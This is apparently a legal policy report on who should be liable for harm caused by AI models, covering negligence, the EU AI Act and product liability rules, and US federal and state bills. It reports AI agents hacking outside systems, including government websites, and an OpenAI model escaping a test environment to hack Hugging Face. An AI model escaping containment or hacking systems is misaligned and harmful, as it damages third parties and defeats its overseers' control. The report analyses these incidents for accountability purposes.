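Liability for developers gained support in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on these incidents on 30 September. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. LaCasse described the bill as planned in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, but Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

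According to Roll Call, the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, describes a stricter test for developers. They would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. On either account, the bill divides responsibility between developers and users. It covers only hacking, so it would not help the pharmacy patient.

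The hearing did not show that Congress agrees, since most other Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths connected to AI cyber incidents. LaCasse reports that the proposal covered deployers as well as developers.

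Reuters reported that in September senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would let the government check a developer's precautions before anyone was hurt. On 7 October, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

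### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Developers already face some liability without a new statute. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, points out that ordinary negligence law clearly applies to AI developers, as it does to anyone whose activities create foreseeable risks of injury. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability" when AI products harm them, which is too strong for physical injuries.

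Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than the stricter rules that many legal scholars would replace it with for AI, because negligence applies to any careless conduct and does not require the sale of a defective product. A developer can be negligent if it lets thieves copy a dangerous model, or if it gives a powerful but well-made model to an obviously unsuitable customer. Negligence also covers a developer's internal use of its models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not sold the model to a deployer, so there was no deployer or user to blame, and product liability might not have applied either.

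Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases. A model that finds security flaws can help both hackers and the people defending computer systems. Under strict liability, the developer might pay for the hackers' attacks without getting credit for the attacks that defenders prevented. A court deciding whether the release was negligent can take both into account.

Negligence law usually doesn't allow claims for purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent and the agent defrauds a customer, the customer may be unable to recover damages from anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. One reason is that the developer created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave, which is a closer connection than an employer has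 to a dishonest employee.

Proving carelessness is a separate difficulty. Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from an accident of a type that normally happens only when someone has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would extend this to AI through what the article calls a "behavioral malfunction doctrine":

1. The injured person shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide.
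2. The case can then go to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless.
3. The jury may find the developer negligent, but it does not have to.

In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear safety expectation.

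The doctrine would work best for a model that nobody had changed. The warfarin answer arguably violated a clear safety expectation, but the fault might lie in either the original model or the fine-tuning, so a jury would have less reason to infer that the laboratory in particular had been careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might impose similar but narrower duties on other companies in the chain, which would help the patient sue the software firm.

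Negligence law only partly satisfies supporters of fixed duties, because a developer can defeat a claim by showing that it was careful, even if the deployer was not. A non-delegable duty would remove that defence for the tasks it covered.

Ramakrishnan also warns that under any form of liability, developers who expect lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose the harm their models do. Legislatures could respond by increasing damages for developers that did not hire independent investigators. The model bill's rule on missing records would help similarly. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and concludes that developers also need regulators who can check their work before anyone is hurt.

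### Punch presses and self-driving cars

An American court dealt with a similar attempt to leave safety to the buyer in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972). John Bexiga operated a punch press, a factory machine that stamps holes in metal. He placed each metal disc by hand and pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram. When he reached in to straighten a disc, his foot pressed the pedal and the ram crushed his hand. Havir had sold the press without any safety device because buyers customarily fitted their own. One known device would have kept both hands away from the ram by requiring the operator to press two buttons at once.

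The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that Havir could not rely on the buyer to fit a safety device if it could feasibly have fitted one itself. The court thought the public interest in safe machines was too important to leave to the "haphazard conduct" of purchasers, and that only a duty on the manufacturer would make sure every press had protection. It also held that Bexiga's own carelessness was no defence, because the device would have been there to prevent exactly that type of accident. It ordered a new trial.

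Developers' contracts leave similar work to their customers. The comparison is strongest for safeguards that suit almost every use of a model, such as refusing to help someone build a biological weapon. A developer can install these once, but if the job is left to deployers, some will forget. The comparison is weaker for a safeguard that only one product needs, such as checking the pharmacy assistant's answers against a database of drug interactions, because the software firm knows it is building a pharmacy product and the laboratory may not.

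The same court limited the rule in *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996). It held that a company which made a metal tank to a buyer's specifications, for use in a larger coffee-processing system, had no duty to fit safety devices to it. The tank was a component and was not dangerous until someone installed it. An AI model sold through an API is closer to the press than to the tank, although a developer might argue that it is also a component. The model can usually answer questions as soon as a customer connects to it, and many developers also sell the same model to the public as a finished chatbot.

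The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before an accident happens. A company must accept responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can use its automated features on the road. This "authorised self-driving entity" needs a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is in control, but must still insure the car and take over when the system properly requests it. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

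The Act supports the idea that users should not be blamed for a machine's decisions. It is less helpful on who should compensate victims. Under an earlier statute from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The responsible company also doesn't have to be the one that trained the AI. A carmaker could buy driving software from a developer and seek authorisation itself. The carmaker, which is in the deployer's position, would then answer to the regulator.

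### Does the doctrine fit AI developers?

The test from *Woodland* is a poor match for most AI supply chains. The table applies its five features to the pharmacy patient and to a child who uses a developer's own chatbot:

| Feature | Pharmacy patient and the laboratory | Child using the developer's chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability or dependence | Present, though the patient depends mainly on the pharmacist | Present |
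| Custody or care under an earlier relationship | Absent | Doubtful, since providing a chatbot is not like taking charge of a child |
| No control over who performs the duty | Present | Present |
| Delegation of part of the defendant's own duty | Doubtful, since the software firm is running its own business | Usually absent, because the developer runs the chatbot itself |
| Negligence in the delegated work | Present only if the laboratory delegated the work that went wrong | Absent if the developer delegated nothing |

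The main objection is that a developer has no custody of the people its models injure and does not hire deployers to do its own job. The council in *Woodland* paid its contractor, but the laboratory in the pharmacy example receives payment from the software firm. The pharmacy chain looks much more like the council, because it accepted the patient, undertook to dispense medicine safely, and relied on other companies for part of that work. If a court treated the assistant's suppliers as contractors and not just as sellers of equipment, *Woodland* could make the chain liable for the laboratory's negligence.

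This objection is convincing against extending *Woodland* directly, but liability in the product cases does not depend on custody or hiring. Ford did not have custody of Chester Vandermark, and its dealers were businesses that sold its cars, but it was still liable for the final checks it left to them. Havir had no relationship with Bexiga. A developer whose terms make customers responsible for checking accuracy somewhat resembles Ford, since it also relies on other businesses to find problems before the product reaches the public.

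A developer could answer that Ford's dealers were finishing a car Ford had designed, whereas deployers often create products the developer never imagined. That argument is strong for the pharmacy assistant's special features but weak for a flaw the model already had when the developer released it.

Legislatures can impose a duty that cannot be passed on even when none of the *Woodland* features is present, as the New South Wales statute for flat owners shows. A similar law for AI would have to name the tasks that stay with the developer. The model bill does this only partly. It treats the developer as the manufacturer even after routine fine-tuning, but leaves courts to decide how much of the retesting the developer is responsible for.

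## The case for sharing responsibility along the chain

Other scholars and lawmakers would divide safety duties among all the companies in the chain and make each one answer for the part it controls, mainly because no single company can see the whole system. A developer knows how it trained and tested the model but often has little idea where customers will use it, while a deployer knows its own product and the people it serves but cannot inspect the training. The European Union has divided duties this way in its AI regulation and its new product liability rules, and Colorado has written a narrower version.

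### What each company can see

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that developers usually have more technical expertise and money, while companies further down the chain better understand the setting in which the model is used. A developer cannot fully anticipate a risk that appears only after a customer connects the model to particular tools and gives it a particular job, so some safety work has to happen after the model has left the developer. They also accept the case for developer duties where every product needs the same safeguard, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content.

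In the pharmacy example, the laboratory could find out whether its model was weak on drug interactions, but it would not know that the pharmacy chain had told staff to drop the usual second check. Dropping that check would turn an occasional wrong answer into an injury. The chain would know it had dropped the check, but could not tell whether fine-tuning had made the model less cautious.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose two rounds of testing to match this division of knowledge. The developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the customer would test its adapted version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can later ask both versions the same questions to see where a fault came from.

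Suppose they ask both versions 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and the fine-tuned assistant gives 90 dangerous answers. Hacker and Holweg's approach would lead to different results depending on the original model:

| Dangerous answers from the original model | Likely source of the fault | Who is liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Fine-tuning | The software firm |
| 88 | The original model | The laboratory |
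| 40 | Both | Both, jointly and severally |

The patient would need access to both versions to run this test, and the laboratory might have withdrawn the original by then. The comparison also shows where a change happened but not who should have prevented it. A laboratory would look careless if it knew that this kind of fine-tuning tends to remove warnings and told nobody, even if its original model gave only two dangerous answers. Hacker and Holweg allow for this by making an exception for developers that fail to warn customers about known limitations.

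### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives separate duties to three kinds of company. A "model provider" puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and is normally the developer. A "system provider" supplies a finished AI product, often built on another company's model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a product in its own work, which is a narrower meaning than this report gives the term. In the pharmacy example, these are the laboratory, the software firm and the pharmacy chain.

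| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Model provider | Article 53: document the model, inform companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55, for the most capable models: evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| Software firm | System provider | If the product is high-risk: manage its risks, make it suitably accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it |
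| Pharmacy chain | Deployer | If the product is high-risk: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs |

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

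A product is high-risk if it falls under certain product safety laws or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as employment or education. The pharmacy assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, which is plausible for software that advises on prescriptions.

A company can also move from one role to another. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. In Hacker and Holweg's reading, an employer whose human resources department uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if its staff check the results by hand.

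The original provider then has to help the new one comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, under an amendment adopted in 2026 this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A developer can therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms, although it must still give the companies that build on its model the information that Article 53 requires.

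The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines are stricter about a related kind of disclaimer. A provider that wants to keep its general-purpose product out of the high-risk category would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

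### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

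The duties of model providers, which have applied since 2 August 2025, did not change. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, confirms that the EU withdrew nothing already in force. For now, model developers' duties apply, but most of the matching duties on high-risk system providers and deployers do not. If the pharmacy assistant is a medical device, the software firm has until August 2028 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device law already applies to it.

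### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A company that builds a model into a product without changing it takes on duties for the product, and the developer keeps the duties for the model. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address this problem.

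According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' suggested indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission expects this to happen "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The new provider's duties then cover only its modification, and the original developer may still have duties of its own.

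A worked example shows how high this threshold is. Suppose the laboratory used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, so the threshold is 10^25. The software firm fine-tunes the model on 5,000 conversations of about 500 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. It runs through them three times, which makes 7.5 million tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the model has 100 billion parameters:

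6 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^6 = 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

The firm would need to use about 2.2 million times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Developers often keep their training compute secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that cannot estimate a model's training compute should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The firm would still fall short of the first of these thresholds by a factor of about 740,000.

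The test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for the largest developers. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Hacker and Holweg note that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. In their hypothetical example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and if it does not count as a provider, nobody has to carry out the Article 55 evaluations on the resulting bot. A company can also make a model riskier by connecting it to dangerous documents or rewriting its standing instructions, neither of which uses any training compute.

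Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test but add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong after a company modifies a model. If the scan found a major new risk, the company would become a provider, however little computing power it had used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on data with a known serious bias would not. The scan would make the test more accurate, but small companies would have to judge risks they may not understand.

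### Should the law regulate fine-tuners directly?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, consider this question for the EU and the UK in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They define "downstream developers" as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's general-purpose model.

The strongest reason to regulate companies that modify a developer's model is that they can undo what the law requires of the developer. A developer might train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and a customer might then remove those refusals with further training. If the law covered only the developer, a regulator could not act against that customer directly. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to train the model on data that the law prohibited the parent company from using. With direct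 rules, well-meaning companies would also know what checks to make.

Modifications can also make a model more capable at little cost. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques for improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A threshold of one third would miss nearly all such improvements.

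One argument against directly regulating the companies that modify AI models is that regulators would struggle to supervise so many. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The cost of compliance would fall most heavily on small companies, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. Many also lack the access to find or fix the problems they cause. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing.

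Making the original developer solely responsible for safety also creates problems. The developer cannot predict every modification, and most of the controls available to it are impractical for open-weight models. If the law held it responsible for everything its customers did, it might ban modifications altogether or monitor customers so closely that it reduced their privacy.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for original developers. Developers would have to work out which modifications could raise risks to an unacceptable level, and put safeguards in place where feasible. Governments would meanwhile track whether modified models were causing harm. If these measures proved insufficient, the law could add duties for a small group of downstream developers:

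1. The original model must already be subject to regulation.
2. The company must have knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way, or have other reasons to believe that its changes could have created unacceptable risks.
3. The company would then have to register with the regulator and show that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the added risk.

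This plan is reasonable for deliberate tampering, but it would probably miss the pharmacy software firm, which did not mean to remove any warnings and may have had no reason to suspect that it had. The Commission's compute test would miss the firm too. Hacker and Holweg's scan might catch the problem, because anyone asking what could go wrong with a fine-tuned pharmacy assistant would think of dangerous drug advice. Williams and colleagues also found few verified examples of harm caused by modified models. They suggest this may be because the link to a modification is hard to prove, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that the risk is small.

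### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets penalties but not rules for compensating injured people. Those rules come from national tort law and from product liability law, which the EU has rewritten for software. The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). A 1985 directive still governs older products.

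Liability under the new directive is strict, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model would be exempt, but a company that releases an open-weight model as part of its business probably would not.

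The software firm is the manufacturer of the pharmacy assistant and is liable for the whole product, including any defective component built into it. The laboratory is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. This rule appears to cover a model that customers reach through an API, because the directive counts software as a product and its definition of a component includes any connected digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The laboratory has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions to the laboratory.

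A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
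- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply to AI products, so that anyone who becomes a provider under the Act would automatically become a manufacturer under the directive. This would make the two laws consistent, but if courts also adopted the one-third compute test, hardly any fine-tuners would become manufacturers by this route. The software firm would still be liable because it made the assistant.

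The laboratory's position depends more on what "control" means. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within its control, which includes any modification it authorises or consents to. The laboratory sells fine-tuning as a service, so a court could hold it liable if fine-tuning removed safety warnings. The laboratory would answer that the fault lay in how the firm designed the assistant. Courts will have to resolve this dispute and decide whether an open-weight licence that lets anyone change a model counts as consent.

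### Who pays the patient under the directive

If both companies are liable to the patient, they are jointly and severally liable. The pharmacy chain's carelessness would not reduce what they owe, because the directive does not allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. A court can reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone the injured person is responsible for, was at fault.

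If the earlier $2 million loss is divided the same way but the software firm has only $200,000, the patient collects everything from the laboratory, which recovers $200,000 from the firm. The chain only used the assistant and is not liable under the directive, so national law determines whether the laboratory can recover the chain's $400,000 share. The laboratory ends up paying $1.4 million if it can and $1.8 million if it cannot.

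No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a developer could not use its terms of service against a consumer who suffered a covered injury. American users of a developer's chatbot may have weaker protection. The ban does not cover agreements between companies. National law governs how they recover money from each other, so an indemnity like OpenAI's could still move the final cost to the software firm.

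The directive protects a small software supplier in one situation, when a larger company builds the supplier's software into its product and agrees in advance not to claim its losses back from the supplier. Such an agreement would help the pharmacy software firm if the chain built the assistant into its own product, but it would not protect the firm against a claim from the laboratory.

Injured people also get help with evidence. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant records. If a company does not disclose them, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court makes the same presumption after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule similar to the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposed for American courts. When a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a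 defect or a causal link is likely. The companies can try to rebut each presumption.

The directive does not cover many other harms, including discrimination, damage to reputation and purely financial loss. For these, people must rely on national law, and Hacker and Holweg expect courts to ask what each company could reasonably have done with the control it had. They cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google did not have to prevent every defamatory search suggestion in advance, but had to act once someone told it about one. Google both developed and ran the feature, so the case does not show how a court would divide such a duty between two companies.

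### National laws are not all ready

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which all 27 member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August 2026. Another twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

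Germany's parliament passed the new law in the week of 9 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, five days before the deadline.

An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the member state has adopted it into national law. The pharmacy patient might therefore have a claim under the new rules in Hungary but not yet in a country that missed the deadline. National laws will also differ slightly where the directive allows it. For example, manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow this defence. The difference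 could matter for AI models, whose developers often discover new failures after release.

### Colorado's division by fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides responsibility between developers and deployers. It applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, when an automated tool materially influences the result. Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose, its known limits and how to monitor it. Deployers must notify the people affected, explain adverse decisions and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

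The liability rules cover discrimination claims under existing state law. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. The bill does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves it where existing law allows it. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to.

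Suppose an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who loses $300,000. A court puts 40 per cent of the fault on the tool's developer and 60 per cent on the employer, which has gone bankrupt. Unless existing law provides for joint liability, the applicant receives only the developer's share, $120,000. Europe's product directive would not cover this claim. But according to Hacker and Holweg, European discrimination law makes any company that contributed significantly to the discrimination jointly and severally liable, even without fault.

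| Issue | EU Product Liability Directive | Colorado SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Unlawful discrimination in consequential decisions |
| What the victim can collect | The full loss from any liable company | Shares according to fault, unless existing law allows more |
| Unintended uses | Courts consider any reasonably foreseeable use | The developer is not liable under the bill |
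| Indemnities between companies | Left to national law | Void if they cover a company's own discrimination, with an exception for developers |

The last row shows where Colorado is stricter with developers. A contract between a developer and a deployer cannot make either pay for the other's violations of discrimination law. OpenAI's standard indemnity, which has no exception for OpenAI's own carelessness, would be void to the extent that it covered OpenAI's own violations. This rule does not apply if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended and the developer had given it the required documentation. Both companies can still buy insurance.

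The focus on intended uses works well for a company that sells hiring software, but less well for the developer of the general-purpose model inside it. Under the bill, a company that makes a component does not count as a developer if another business built the component into a decision tool without the component maker's "actual knowledge". The bill also excludes chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, as long as their usage policy prohibits such use. A frontier developer could therefore reduce its exposure by writing a broad prohibition and not asking what its customers build. OpenAI's current policy might not be enough, because it allows automated decisions about employment and credit if a human reviews them.

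### Does a shared duty become nobody's duty?

The obvious objection to sharing responsibility is that each company may assume another has done the work. In the pharmacy example, the laboratory might expect the software firm to retest the model after fine-tuning, while the firm relies on the laboratory's original tests and the pharmacy chain relies on them both. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and conclude that rules which mainly require providers to disclose information do not solve it.

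Supporters of sharing can reply that the law can specify each role. It could require the laboratory to supply test questions and warn about risky kinds of fine-tuning, the software firm to run the tests on its own version, and the chain to keep its second check and report errors. Williams and colleagues propose similar steps for voluntary guidance. The roles would need to be this specific, because a general instruction to cooperate would leave the same gap.

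Joint liability addresses another part of the objection, because the patient does not have to work out which company failed before collecting from one that can pay. Chief Justice Traynor gave a similar reason in *Vandermark* for holding both Ford and its dealer liable. But the patient can collect only from companies that meet the conditions for liability. If the court finds that the laboratory's model was not defective and that the laboratory had no control over the fine-tuning, the patient is left with a claim against a bankrupt software firm and whatever the pharmacy chain owes under national law. The European Union allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but does not require them to.

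Current European rules define some roles clearly and leave others open. The AI Act requires the developer to evaluate its most capable models, but Articles 53 and 55 do not expressly require it to retest each customer's version. Under the compute test, the software firm does not count as a model provider, and its duties as a high-risk system provider do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the main reason for either company to retest the assistant is that it might have to compensate the patient in full.

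## The case for holding deployers and users responsible

Some developers and lawmakers object to making a developer pay for what other people do with its model. They would place responsibility mainly on the deployer or user who chose how to use the model. Some of their proposals make that party liable, while others only protect the developer, which may leave an injured person with no compensation.

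### Why the party that picks the use might answer for it

The laboratory cannot study the dangers of every use of a general-purpose model. The model behind the pharmacy assistant could also draft leases, mark homework or write computer games. The pharmacy chain deals with only one use. It knows that some of its customers take warfarin, and it could quickly bring back the second check. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. For dangers that come from a particular use, that party is often the deployer.

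Liability for other people's mistakes could also lead developers to withhold useful models. Suppose 10,000 small health companies each pay a developer $500 a year, or $5 million in total. Their products bring the public $60 million of benefits a year, but the careless companies cause $8 million of injuries. A developer that had to pay for all the injuries would lose at least $3 million a year and might ban health uses. It could instead charge each company another $300 a year, but careful companies would then pay for injuries caused by careless ones, because the developer cannot easily tell them apart.

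The case is strongest when someone sets out to do harm. A blackmailer who uses a chatbot to write threatening letters chose the crime and could have written them without AI. A developer could prevent such letters only by reading its customers' messages or refusing many innocent requests. The case is weaker when the developer could easily have prevented the harm, and courts sometimes hold suppliers liable for misuse they should have expected.

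### The White House framework

The Trump administration adopted part of this view in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026. The framework, which has no legal force, recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers and users, including laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud.

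It is unclear how much the sentence about third parties would change the law. "Penalise" covers fines, but it may not cover damages that a developer owes to an injured person. "Unlawful conduct" describes a hacker better than a pharmacist who makes an honest mistake. The law firm Proskauer distinguishes the proposal from Section 230, a 1996 US statute that stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post, but thinks the proposal would serve a similar purpose. The White House wrote its proposal as a limit on state penalties.

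The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* distinguishes a company's duties in designing its product from liability for what others do with it. The framework itself supports some design duties, such as requiring AI services likely to be used by children to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because many harms involve both a product's design and someone's misuse of it. If a fraudster uses a voice model to imitate someone's grandson, a state could blame the fraudster's crime or the developer's failure to stop people from copying voices without consent.

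Keeping general laws in force may also help victims less than it appears. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, developers sued over suicides and violence deny liability under both of the general laws that victims rely on. They argue that product liability doesn't cover chatbots because chatbots are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy. If courts accept both arguments, preserving general laws will help these families very little.

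### What Congress has done since

Congress has not enacted the recommendation, and its main AI bills have taken a different approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would block state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years. It would leave general laws, common-law remedies and state rules on the use of AI in place. In its guide *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods warns companies that use AI not to assume that the draft would remove product liability or other state claims.

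The draft would still limit which companies states could regulate directly. A state could require the pharmacy chain to check the assistant's answers, but probably could not require the laboratory to test its model on drug interactions before release. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that all the core safety work happens at the developer. That is too strong, since the missing second check was the chain's responsibility. But the criticism is fair when the fault is in the original model, because the chain cannot repair it.

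The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July, would override state law more narrowly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not add duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but they could still regulate deployers and users. In return, the largest developers would have federal duties, including continuing assessment by licensed auditors.

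The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) grants auditors an immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophe follows their assessment, victims can sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Neither summary lists a similar protection for developers.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The proposal would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. After winning both houses in the November elections, Democrats began preparing bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*,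 2026). The White House's clause on third parties is therefore less likely to pass in the next Congress.

### Illinois and "critical harms"

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have protected developers even from claims about their own carelessness. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February, and OpenAI supported it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the support as a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills.

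The bill covers models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training or more than $100 million of computing. It protects their developers from liability for a "critical harm", which must meet two tests:

- The harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion of property damage.
- The model causes or materially enables it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

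A developer qualifies if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its test results. The protocol must summarise, among other things, how the developer tests for critical harms and protects its model from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for these tests. A developer can also qualify by producing a similar protocol and either accepting the European Union's safety requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

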